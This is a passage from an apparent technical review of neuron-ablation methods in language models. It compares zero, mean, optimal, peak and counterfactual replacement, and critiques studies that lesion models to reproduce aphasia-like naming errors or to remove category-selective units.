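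The choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Importance rankings were similar under optimal and counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, but the correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was only 0.590. The median ratio between the counterfactual and optimal losses was close to one, at 88.9%, but the average loss was 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation, so a few components must have done far more harm when they received values from another prompt.

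These results are for whole heads and layers, and single neurons may behave differently. A layer's replacement is a long vector with many entries to tune, whereas a neuron's is one number. Li and Janson also acknowledge that fitted constants may bring out a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. Optimal ablation therefore measures how well the rest of the model could perform without the component's information. A concept that survives it may not survive a cruder replacement, and the model may be reaching the answer through a different mechanism.

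To fit the constants, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation data has not improved for 150 steps. The best constants depend on which other neurons are removed, so a study with 100 random sets of neurons would need 100 such runs. The mean takes little computation and can replace fitted constants where later layers respond roughly linearly. If they are exactly linear and the loss is squared distance, the mean is the optimal constant.

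Training with dropout could also make zero a better replacement value. Li and Janson point out that a model trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as a missing value, which reduces spoofing when a researcher later zeroes the same kind of unit. Dropout also encourages the model to spread its computations over more components, so the ablation becomes more accurate but the model becomes harder to break down into separate parts.

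### Aiming for the peak

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, similarly suppose that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is present, and that moving it away from that default adds noise to later layers. The mean can be a bad estimate of the default. For example, some neurons in RoBERTa have two peaks in their distribution of activations, neither at zero, so their mean could be a value they rarely take. Peak ablation, the method they propose, instead sets each neuron to its most common value.

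They tested it by removing random neurons, 10% at a time, and measuring how often each model predicted the right token in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The table gives that accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random selections. The resampling row covers three versions, which take values from random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT.

| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
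|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| 50% removed, peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| 50% removed, mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| 50% removed, zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| 50% removed, resampling | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 |
| 90% removed, peak | 12.8 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| 90% removed, mean | 12.6 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| 90% removed, zero | 11.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |

With 50% of neurons removed, replacing their activity with the peak did the least harm in all three language models, but its advantage over the mean was small. In OPT the difference was 2.2 points, and the mean's result varied by ±1.8. At 90%, the order reversed in RoBERTa, and in an image model the peak, mean and zero results did not differ significantly. Resampling did much more damage, but two of its three versions used gibberish, so the experiment is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary text.

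Pochinkov and colleagues studied neurons inside attention layers. Most of these neurons have values centred on zero, which explains why replacing their activity with zero did nearly as well as replacing it with the peak, their most common value. They avoided feed-forward neurons because the activation function in those layers favours positive values. In a ReLU layer where most neurons are silent on most inputs, the peak is exactly zero, so peak and zero ablation would usually be the same. Using the peak should matter most for the minority of neurons whose peak is well away from zero.

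### States the model never met in training

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing a neuron's activity with a value it naturally takes can still produce a combination of activities that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, one input sits at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough swaps, some combination will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

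Li and Janson argue that nearly every change to an internal component takes a model outside its natural states, because the neurons in a layer largely determine one another's values. The practical question is whether the change affects later layers. Adding a change v to a layer's activations h does not affect multiplication by the next weight matrix W if Wv = 0, since W(h + v) then equals Wh. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, and contrast it with "pernicious" divergence, which activates hidden pathways. These pathways can produce the behaviour the researcher expected, so observing that behaviour does not rule them out.

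Researchers can check a replacement by comparing the altered activity with the natural variation between inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of intervention on Gemma 3. The altered vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Their cosine similarity to the originals exceeded 0.99, which the paper also describes as well within the natural range. But that range was 0.997 to 1, so a similarity of 0.992 would exceed 0.99 and still fall outside it. Cosine similarity is also too coarse a measure when different inputs already have a similarity of 0.997. In the tool example, switching on unit B could do a lot of damage while barely changing the direction of a vector with thousands of entries. A better warning sign would be units in later layers going above the highest or below the lowest value they reach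 on intact runs.

### What a counterfactual leaves in place

Counterfactual ablation limits conflicting signals by replacing a neuron's activity with its activity on a nearly identical input. For addition, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, pair "86 + 15" with "86 + 16". The replacement changes a neuron that responds to the second number, but it barely changes one that marks the input as an addition problem, because that neuron has about the same value on both inputs. The model may still be unable to add without that neuron.

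The same applies to any concept that the two inputs share. Swapping "hammer" for "saw" tests how the model distinguishes one tool from another, but leaves in place whatever it uses to represent tools in general. Swapping "hammer" for "kitten" tests that general representation, but leaves anything common to both words, such as their being nouns. High accuracy after counterfactual ablation therefore can't show that a shared concept is robust, because the experiment never removed it.

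A counterfactual can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In the addition example, the borrowed values favour 102 over 101. On a two-choice test between those answers, accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from guessing, which would make the retained fraction negative. Such a result shows that the neurons contribute to the model's choice between the two answers, but not how well the model would do if those neurons carried no information.

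Some categories are hard to test this way. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so the position for "city" receives activity from "a", and the position for "in" receives activity from "city". Negation could then look fragile only because the tokens in its pairs are misaligned. A category whose pairs swap one word for another would be much less affected.

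### When the choice changes the result

Recent studies that tried both zero and the mean often found similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. General performance fell by 1.0% either way. When researchers damage weights instead of activity, an overall mean may hardly differ from zero because the weights average close to zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), the two had almost the same effect on the model's predictions, although row and column means changed the generated text more.

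Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, got a less reassuring result. In seven models, they selected the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most to each of BLiMP's 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Zeroing these units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82. The effect of ablating the selected units barely changed, but the gap between them and random units shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1.

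In five of the models, average activity was so close to zero that the two replacements were nearly identical. Most of the change in the random result therefore probably came from the other two, Gemma and GPT-2 XL, and each would have had to lose about 14 extra points. The paper leaves unclear whether each unit received its own mean or all units shared one. A shared mean would not be the usual value of any particular unit, which might explain why replacing activity with the mean did more harm than replacing it with zero.

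Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a shift in the other direction. They compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own feed-forward neurons with how much it lost when they ablated other tasks' neurons. Averaged over five models, the difference was 29.4 points when they replaced activity with zeros and 36.1 when they used means. Switching from zeros to means raised the difference from 19.9 to 32.2 in Llama-3.2-3B but barely changed it in Qwen3-4B. They took the means from altered versions of the task being tested, so other tasks' neurons stayed close to their normal values on that task. This would reduce the accuracy lost from ablating those neurons and make each task's own neurons look more specific to it.

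So mean ablation isn't always less damaging or more consistent than zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which ablated neurons in models trained to score answers, found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation, and used zero ablation for its main experiments. The choice of replacement can also change which category loses the most accuracy. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues found that formal reasoning lost the most under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language lost the most under zero ablation. A claim that one category is more fragile than another needs support from at least two replacements, tested on the same neurons and items.

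An ablation's effect depends on where the replacement happens as well as on the replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a head on a copying task: zeroing the head's own output, and zeroing entries of the attention layer's final output, after a matrix has mixed the heads. Across heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of just 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

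The equivalent mistake in a feed-forward layer is to zero an entry of FF(x), which mixes contributions from every neuron, instead of one of the values hᵢ. In gated models such as Llama, a neuron's value is the product of σ's output and a second number. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, but if a researcher replaces only σ's output with its mean, the neuron's value still varies with the input because the other factor does.

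## Random damage and which words and abilities go first

Adding noise to a neuron is a poor test of whether a model can do without it, but noise is useful for finding which words a model loses first under untargeted damage. Clinicians study a similar question in people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, by asking them to name pictures. In 2026, researchers at the University of South Carolina gave one of these clinical tests to a damaged language model and compared its mistakes with those of patients. Their results provide fairly good evidence about which words are easily lost, but much less about which kinds of concept are.

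### A naming test for a damaged model

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA 1.6 to name each of the 175 pictures in the Philadelphia Naming Test in one word. LLaVA 1.6 is an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The human data came from 88 people with long-term aphasia, who had taken the test in a total of 1,007 sessions.

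The researchers damaged one layer of the language model at a time and left the image encoder intact. In that layer, they chose between 10% and 100% of the units at random and multiplied each weight w belonging to those units by a random factor:

w′ = w(1 + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise level σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. A unit here is one of the 5,120 entries of the vector that passes from layer to layer, together with the weights that line up with it, so it is not a feed-forward neuron. The model made about 37 million attempts across 40 layers, ten shares of units, ten noise levels, 50 random seeds and 185 pictures (ten of them warm-ups).

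This procedure removes nothing, but it changes the weights substantially. At σ = 1.1, about 18% of the affected weights change sign, and at 2.0 about 31% do. Relative to the original value, noise of this size matches dropout at rates between 0.55 and 0.80. Unlike dropout, the noise is applied to each weight separately and stays the same for the whole test, so each seed produces one fixed pattern of damage. Because the noise is never weak, light damage in this experiment means damage to few units or to a late layer.

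### Stethoscopes, slippers and balls

For each picture, Yang and colleagues calculated how often the patients named it correctly and how often the model did, averaged over the damage settings. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. ρ was 0.50 for the damaged model and 0.13 for the intact one. Pictures that patients often misnamed tended to be misnamed by the damaged model too, although each ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

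The rise from 0.13 to 0.50 is partly a ceiling effect. In July, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had found in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* that the intact LLaVA named 158 of the same 175 pictures. Pass or fail gives a ranking with only two levels, so ρ could not have exceeded about 0.51 even if the 17 failures had been exactly the pictures that patients found hardest. Damage splits the passes into robust and fragile ones, which makes a higher correlation with the patients' ranking possible.

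The 50 seeds gave nearly identical values of ρ, all between 0.488 and 0.508. But the 95% interval for ρ is wider, from 0.37 to 0.61, because there are only 175 pictures, no matter how many times the model names them.

| Picture | Patients correct | Damaged model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope | 16% | 24% |
| Microscope | 18% | 45% |
| Binoculars | 28% | 34% |
| Thermometer | 30% | 45% |
| Crutches | 32% | 37% |
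| Slippers | 31% | 1% |
| Celery | 39% | Under 1% |
| Iron | 52% | Under 1% |
| Ball | 63% | 4% |

The stethoscope was the hardest picture for patients and a hard one for the model. The November paper also counts the microscope among the model's hardest pictures, but its score of 45% was far higher than the scores for slippers, celery, iron or ball.

The scores for those four pictures are probably floor effects and don't show that words like "ball" are fragile. The model's averages include very light lesions, so a score of 1% or less means that it almost certainly couldn't name the picture even before it was damaged. Its wrong answers suggest that the problem was visual. For the ball and the iron, more than half of its answers were words unrelated to the object. For celery, 46% were words related in meaning, so the model may have made out a vegetable but not which one. Yang and colleagues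 likewise attribute the slippers result to visual ambiguity.

ρ rose to 0.56 when Yang and colleagues left out the 13 pictures on which the model's error profile differed most from the patients'. Removing the pictures with the largest differences tends to improve agreement whatever the cause, so this figure is too high. The July study used a better rule, excluding the 17 pictures that the intact model could not name. The November paper's list of the ten easiest pictures for patients must be wrong, because it includes the crown at 50% and omits the ball at 63%.

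### Length, frequency and age of acquisition

Stethoscope, microscope, binoculars and thermometer are all instruments, but they are also long, fairly rare words that children learn late. The table therefore may not show that damage destroys knowledge of instruments first.

Word length alone could make the two rankings of difficult words agree, even if the damaged model and the patients fail for unrelated reasons. LLaVA writes words in pieces, and a long or rare word usually takes more of them. If a damaged model has an 80% chance of getting each piece right, it completes a three-piece word only 51% of the time. Patients have more sounds to assemble in a long word and so more chances to get one wrong.

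Yang and colleagues compared words by syllable count. The match between patients and model was 0.42 for short words, 0.46 for medium ones and 0.66 for long ones. Length doesn't fully explain the match, since it persists among short words, but syllable count is only a rough guide to how many tokens the model has to produce.

The November study did not test whether word frequency or age of acquisition explains the ranking. The standard check is a partial correlation. If p is the patients' ranking, m the model's and f word frequency, the match that remains after allowing for frequency is

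ρ(p, m | f) = (ρ_pm − ρ_pf · ρ_mf) / √((1 − ρ_pf²)(1 − ρ_mf²))

If word frequency had a correlation of 0.5 with each ranking, controlling for frequency would reduce the correlation between the two rankings from 0.50 to 0.33. If it had a correlation of 0.7 with each, the correlation between them would fall to 0.02, and frequency would explain nearly all of the match. Published lists give the frequency and age of acquisition of most common English nouns, so anyone with the per-picture scores could check this quickly.

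There is also little evidence that the ranking carries over to other models. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on four 7-billion-parameter models and reported correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 with the patients' ranking, but each figure is the best from about 3,000 damage settings tried on that model. With 175 pictures, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.076, so the best of 300 independent ones would average about 0.22, and the best of 3,000 about 0.27. Neighbouring settings are not independent, so the best chance result from the search would average less than 0.27, by an unknown amount. A fairer test would choose the setting on half the pictures and measure the correlation on the other half.

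### From "pencil" to "sassd"

Wrong answers can show how much of a concept is left. The July study gives these examples, with layers numbered from 0:

| Picture | Answer | Type of error | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Pencil | Related in meaning and sound | Layer 0, 10% of units, σ = 1.1 |
| Pear | Pair | Related in sound | Layer 1, 10% of units, σ = 1.1 |
| Peas | Corn | Related in meaning | Layer 4, 10% of units, σ = 1.4 |
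| Tractor | Ideas | Unrelated word | Layer 10, 50% of units, σ = 1.4 |
| Tractor | Sassd | Nonword | Layer 23, 40% of units, σ = 2.0 |

Yang and colleagues picked these examples because they are easy to recognise, so they show the types of error but not how common each one is. They ordered the errors by dose, defined as σ multiplied by the share of units damaged. Accuracy on the 158 usable pictures fell from 96.5% at the lowest dose to 0.6% at the highest. It dropped below 50% at a dose of 0.73 (equivalent to σ = 1.46 on half the units), and nonwords became more common than correct names at 1.21. As damage to the last ten layers increased, the model's answers shifted gradually from correct names to words related in meaning, and then to nonwords. Damage to the first ten layers quickly led to nonwords or no answer.

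The end of this sequence is uncertain. According to one passage in the July paper, missing answers are most common at intermediate doses and then give way to nonwords, but according to another, they dominate at the highest doses. The share of names that survive the heaviest damage also differs, at 0.6% in the July paper and 10% to 25% in the November one. The scoring rules also count descriptions as "no response", so a model that described a stethoscope as something doctors listen with would get the same score as one that produced nothing, even though it would have kept the concept and lost only the name.

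Words related in meaning to the correct answer are also a minority of the errors, an estimated one in seven in one setting of the November study. In that setting, the model named about half the pictures correctly, and an estimated 4.3% of all its answers were related to the correct word in meaning only and 3.0% in both meaning and sound.

The order in which errors appear, with related words first and nonwords or silence later, depends on the software. Yang and colleagues tested the four smaller models with a second program that applied the same kind of noise. Across all damage settings, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA gave unrelated words 65.6% of the time and words related only in meaning 0.01% of the time, and it almost never failed to answer. The original 13-billion-parameter model behaved the same way in the second program, so they attribute the difference to the program and not to model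 size. Until someone finds the cause, this order is a result for one model in one program.

The July study also compared adding noise with setting weights to zero, by counting how many patients' error profiles the damaged model could reproduce. In an early group of 81 patients, the model reproduced all seven answer types for 36.5% of them with noise, and for 26.5% and 6.7% with two versions of zeroing. Both versions silence the chosen units completely and should have the same effect, so the gap between them suggests that their code differs in some other way. The results of zeroing also depended more on which units were chosen, so a study that ablates random units probably needs more seeds than one that adds noise.

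Li, Zhang and Rudzicz (2018) tried a version of this experiment before large language models existed. In *Dropout during inference as a model for neurological degeneration*, they trained a network to caption photographs and then turned on dropout while it was writing. The network kept its information about the photograph and the sentence so far in a single hidden vector, and they applied new dropout to that vector after every word.

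| Dropout while writing | Score, trained without dropout | Score, trained with dropout at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
| 0.2 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The score is BLEU-4, which measures overlap with captions written by people. Damaged captions tended to begin normally and then repeat a word or turn to nonsense, as in "a small white kitten with red collar and yellow chihuahua chihuahua chihuahua". Errors built up from word to word, so later words were more likely to be wrong. Researchers comparing concepts in free text therefore need to put them at similar positions, or the concepts that usually come last will look fragile.

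The captioning network also chose whole words from a fixed list, so it could not produce a nonword like "sassd". LLaVA can, because it builds words from pieces. Whether heavy damage leads to nonwords therefore depends partly on how a model produces its output.

### Why a category can outlast its members

A damaged model that calls a cat a dog can no longer tell the two animals apart, but it can still tell animals from everything else. Hinton and Shallice's small reading network made this kind of mistake when it read CAT as "dog".

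As damage increases, related words replace the correct word before unrelated ones do because similar things have similar scores. This doesn't require a separate, sturdier store for categories. Suppose an intact model scores "cat" 1 point above "dog" and 4 points above "hammer", and damage adds a random error to each gap. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, "dog" overtakes "cat" about 16% of the time, and "hammer" does so about 0.003% of the time. If the standard deviation is 4, the figures are 40% and 16%. The vocabulary contains thousands of words as unrelated to cats as "hammer" is, so at that point one of them will probably score highest.

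In a picture-naming test, the damaged language model's wrong answers may also stay in the right category because the image encoder is intact. The encoder still supplies information about fur, ears and legs, which may be enough for the model to name an animal. Answering "corn" for a picture of peas could likewise come from what the picture shows rather than from surviving knowledge of vegetables. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by asking for the same words from written definitions instead of pictures.

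### Damage by component and depth

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* tests text-only models and varies the place of the damage more systematically. Its researchers took five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In one weight matrix of one layer at a time, they set a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights to zero. They did this for seven matrices: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layer, and the gate, up and down matrices of the feed-forward layer. (Gate and up produce the two factors that make up a neuron's value, and down is W_out.)

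The damaged models produced 112,426 outputs in response to 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a scene or repeat a sentence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each output for 21 symptoms adapted from a clinical test for aphasia.

Feed-forward and attention damage were almost equally harmful, producing at least one symptom in 59.4% and 56.8% of outputs respectively. The mix of symptoms differed slightly, but by more than chance would explain. Unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage, and false starts were 1.0 point more common. The other differences that the paper lists are not statistically significant after correction for testing 21 symptoms. The paper also describes attention damage as especially harmful to fluency, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because it classes false starts as a fluency symptom and they were more common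 after feed-forward damage.

Single outputs from one Gemma model show larger contrasts. The prompt asked for a description of a boy pushing a girl. After the researchers removed the gate matrix in the first layer, the model wrote "the" over and over. Without the key matrix in layer 12, it repeated one correct sentence about the boy and the girl. Without the up matrix in layer 8, it wrote "The boy has a thing. They are doing the thing now." That last answer still referred to the people, but it used "thing" in place of the details of the event.

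The depth of the damage mattered more than the type of matrix damaged. Damage to the earliest layers did the most harm overall, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through the model produced almost no symptoms. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the very first layers. Unclear meaning and invented words peaked when the damage was in the first half of the model. Symptoms resembling speech problems, such as false starts and garbled sounds, peaked when it was around 60% of the way through. The evidence for garbled sounds is slight, because phonological symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of outputs on average.

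The naming studies found that damage to early layers is worse. In the July study, LLaVA's average accuracy was 20.2% with damage to the first layer and 71.9% with damage to the last. This is expected because every later layer works from the damaged layer's output. But Yang and colleagues found that, at high noise, nonwords were concentrated in roughly the last 12 of the 40 layers, where *Artificial Aphasias* found that lesions hardly mattered. The match with patients' difficulties also depended on which layer was damaged. In the November study, ρ was about 0.10 for damage to layers 5 and 6, reached 0.53 at layer 22 and was 0.42 at the last layer.

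The kind of damage may account for some of this disagreement. *Artificial Aphasias* tested a model with 7 billion parameters and had to damage several layers at once, because removing a matrix from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. In the larger LLaVA, noise in a single layer ruined naming. The comparison is rough, since the tests were different and the noise hit every matrix in the layer. Still, scrambled weights make a layer add something false to the token's vector, whereas missing weights only reduce what it adds. Much of what looks like fragility in the naming studies may therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

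Training also changes how well a model withstands damage. Across the billion-parameter models, those trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than the base versions, although the relative frequency of different symptoms was similar. A concept may therefore survive better in one model than in another because the whole model is more resistant to damage, not because of the concept itself.

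### How human the symptoms are

*Artificial Aphasias* also applied its checklist to 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. The table gives the average share of samples with a symptom of each kind.

| Kind of symptom | Human speech | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
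| Sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

Trouble finding words, the most typical symptom of aphasia, appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' outputs. Loops of repeated text appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the outputs. The models' rate was high partly because the most likely token was selected at every step. In a smaller test with random sampling and a penalty for repeating words, loops after damage to the gate matrix disappeared. The shortage of grammatical and word-finding problems is harder to attribute to the way the text was generated.

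Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Among the 561 texts that speech-language specialists labelled by hand, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

Other studies report closer resemblances. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for two types of aphasia: Broca's, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They trained copies of two OLMo models on speech from patients of each type, found the components that contributed most to that training, and damaged increasing numbers of them. This lowered the models' scores on a clinical aphasia test in a more systematic and aphasia-like way than damaging the same number of random components.

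That result is compatible with the large differences in *Artificial Aphasias*. Wang and colleagues used patients' speech to choose what to damage, so they were looking for a resemblance. Their main measure is a single severity score from 0 to 100, and very different mixtures of symptoms can produce the same score. *Artificial Aphasias* also found that some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others when the researchers selected for resemblance. Neither result suggests that random damage will make a model lose words the way a patient does.

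In the July naming study, Yang and colleagues claim to match individual patients. For 97.8% of 278 patients, they found a lesion to the model that reproduced the patient's scores on at least six of the seven answer types, to within the normal variation between two tests of the same person. But they had 200,000 damaged versions of the model to choose from for each patient. When they drew only five damage settings at random, at least one matched for 34.9% of patients. With five artificial profiles, which had the same range of scores for each answer type but no links between the types, the figure was 25.8%. In this comparison, the model's actual pattern of errors added about nine percentage points, a much smaller advantage than the 97.8% suggests.

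Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared the model's errors with the location of patients' brain damage. They fitted a formula that predicts a patient's lesion from the patient's naming errors and applied it to the damaged LLaVA's errors. They then compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming settings.

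Passing this test shows that the model's mix of errors falls within the human range, but not that the model's layers correspond to parts of the brain. The formula gives similar lesions for similar errors, so a made-up error profile could also pass if enough real patients had a similar one. Fridriksson and colleagues also fitted the final version of the formula to all their patients, including the five they used for comparison.

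### Animals, tools and places

There is little evidence on whether knowledge of tools survives better than knowledge of animals, the question that opened the discussion of test items. The picture-naming studies rank individual words and types of error but do not report results by semantic category, and the symptoms in *Artificial Aphasias* concern how a model writes rather than its subject matter.

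The closest test is a control experiment in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters two sentences on different topics and asked which one was about, for example, animals. The topic pairs were animals and cities, gardening and vehicles, ocean and mountains, sports and music, and weather and technology. While the model read one of the sentences, the researchers applied dropout to the outputs of every attention and feed-forward layer. Accuracy stayed at 95% or more up to a dropout rate of 0.46 in the most sensitive models and 0.86 in the most resistant.

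These rates are high, but the test was easy in two ways. One sentence was always intact, so a model could recognise its topic and answer by elimination. The dropout also left the word embeddings alone, so the vectors for words such as "retriever" entered the network undamaged. Fornasiere and colleagues report only averages over all five pairs, which hide any difference between animals and cities. It would be useful to damage both sentences and score each topic separately.

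The 175 naming pictures could be used for a rough first comparison, but it would reliably detect only large differences. Suppose a researcher finds 20 animals and 20 tools among them, and accuracy under damage varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 0.2 × √(2/20), or 0.063. She would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 18 percentage points and would often miss smaller gaps, even if she matched the two sets carefully.

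### Asking a damaged model about itself

Asking a damaged model whether it still knows what a hammer is may be less reliable than using test items, because its answer may reflect the damage itself rather than the loss of the concept. In their main experiment, Fornasiere and colleagues showed each model two sentences, disturbed its activity on one of them and asked which one. At high enough dropout rates, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

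The models could often report a disturbance without a second sentence for comparison. With no dropout or noise, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest dropout rate that still left them able to answer simple questions, most reported one at least 66% of the time. One model, Qwen3-32B, could also tell dropout from noise to some extent. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter", it correctly chose "jitter" for strong noise 86.7% of the time.

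On control questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French, the models said yes at most 17.1% of the time under the same disturbances. This rules out the explanation that damage merely makes a model say yes. A damaged model that reports trouble with the word "hammer" may therefore be responding to the dropout rather than to any loss of knowledge about hammers.

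A model's denial that it has been disturbed is no more reliable. Olmo 3.1 32B could locate a disturbed sentence very accurately but rarely said yes when the researchers asked whether they had disturbed a single one. They compared versions of the model from different stages of training and traced this to the stage that teaches it to prefer some answers over others. After that stage, the model answered "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Experimenters therefore still have to test whether a concept survived by asking questions that depend on it, such as a question about nails to test the concept of a hammer.

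## Removing the neurons a category depends on

Random damage shows which words a model loses easily, but not which neurons those words depend on. To find those neurons, researchers first pick the ones that seem to matter most for one category, as Pochinkov and Schoots did for computer code. They then remove only those neurons and test the model on that category and others. If they remove neurons picked for arithmetic and the model fails at arithmetic but not grammar, arithmetic depended on those neurons more than grammar did. If arithmetic survives too, the same information may be stored elsewhere in the model, or the researchers may have picked the wrong neurons.

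It is easy to pick the wrong neurons when trying to remove the ones a category depends on. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, trained GPT-2 to sort messages by emotion. For each emotion, they zeroed the 30% of units in a late layer that ranked highest for it. When they ranked units by their activity on joyful messages, accuracy on joy fell by 87.9 percentage points. When they ranked them by the weights of a small classifier trained to recognise emotions, accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and when they used differences in average activity, it rose by 4.5 points. Joy is the most common label in that dataset, so a damaged model that labelled every message as joy could also appear to have kept the category.

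### Contrasting two kinds of input

One way to pick units is to compare their activity on two kinds of input. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long. For each input they recorded every entry of the vector that leaves each block, which comes to 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B. They then ranked the units by Welch's t:

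t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average size of a unit's activity on one kind of input, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of inputs. A unit that averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.5 on made-up words, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, gets a t of 0.4/0.091, or 4.4. A unit with the same averages but half the standard deviation gets 8.8, so a small, consistent difference can rank above a larger, more variable one.

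AlKhamissi and colleagues located language-selective units in 18 models and ablated them in ten. With the most selective 1% of its units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% was removed instead. Even removing the top 0.125%, about 164 units in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

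Removing the units hurt the models' ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive far more than it hurt their performance on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tests rely on other units. But if the intact models were already close to guessing on those tests, their scores had little room to fall, which could produce the same pattern.

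Their results for reasoning and social understanding were mixed. They identified reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, ablated the top 1%, and tested the models on 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. They expected accuracy to fall more on harder questions, and saw this clearly in three of ten models. But this pattern is difficult to detect because models start closer to chance on hard questions. A model that scores 60% on easy four-choice questions and 30% on hard ones can lose 35 points on the easy questions before reaching chance (25%), but only 5 on the hard ones.

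To find social units, the researchers contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten stories about outdated photographs or signs. Ablating these units made four of ten models do worse on false-belief questions than random ablation did. Ten stories of each kind is very few for ranking so many units. Even if activity varied at random, about 1% of units would reach a t of 2.55, and those units would be enough to fill the whole ablated set. The mixed results may therefore mean that some models have no specialised social units, or that the ranking did not find them.

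A researcher can check a ranking of units by computing it twice, each time on a different half of the items. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast and found that the two top-1% sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the contrast. The overlap expected by chance is 1%, and they also found 1% when they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random.

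When the researchers ablated the units for each grammatical contrast, accuracy did not fall more for contrasts with more repeatable units. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error even if the model hardly uses it to choose between sentences.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is a way of ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. It needs pairs of inputs with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Let m be the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102, before it converts scores to probabilities. Neuron i then gets the value

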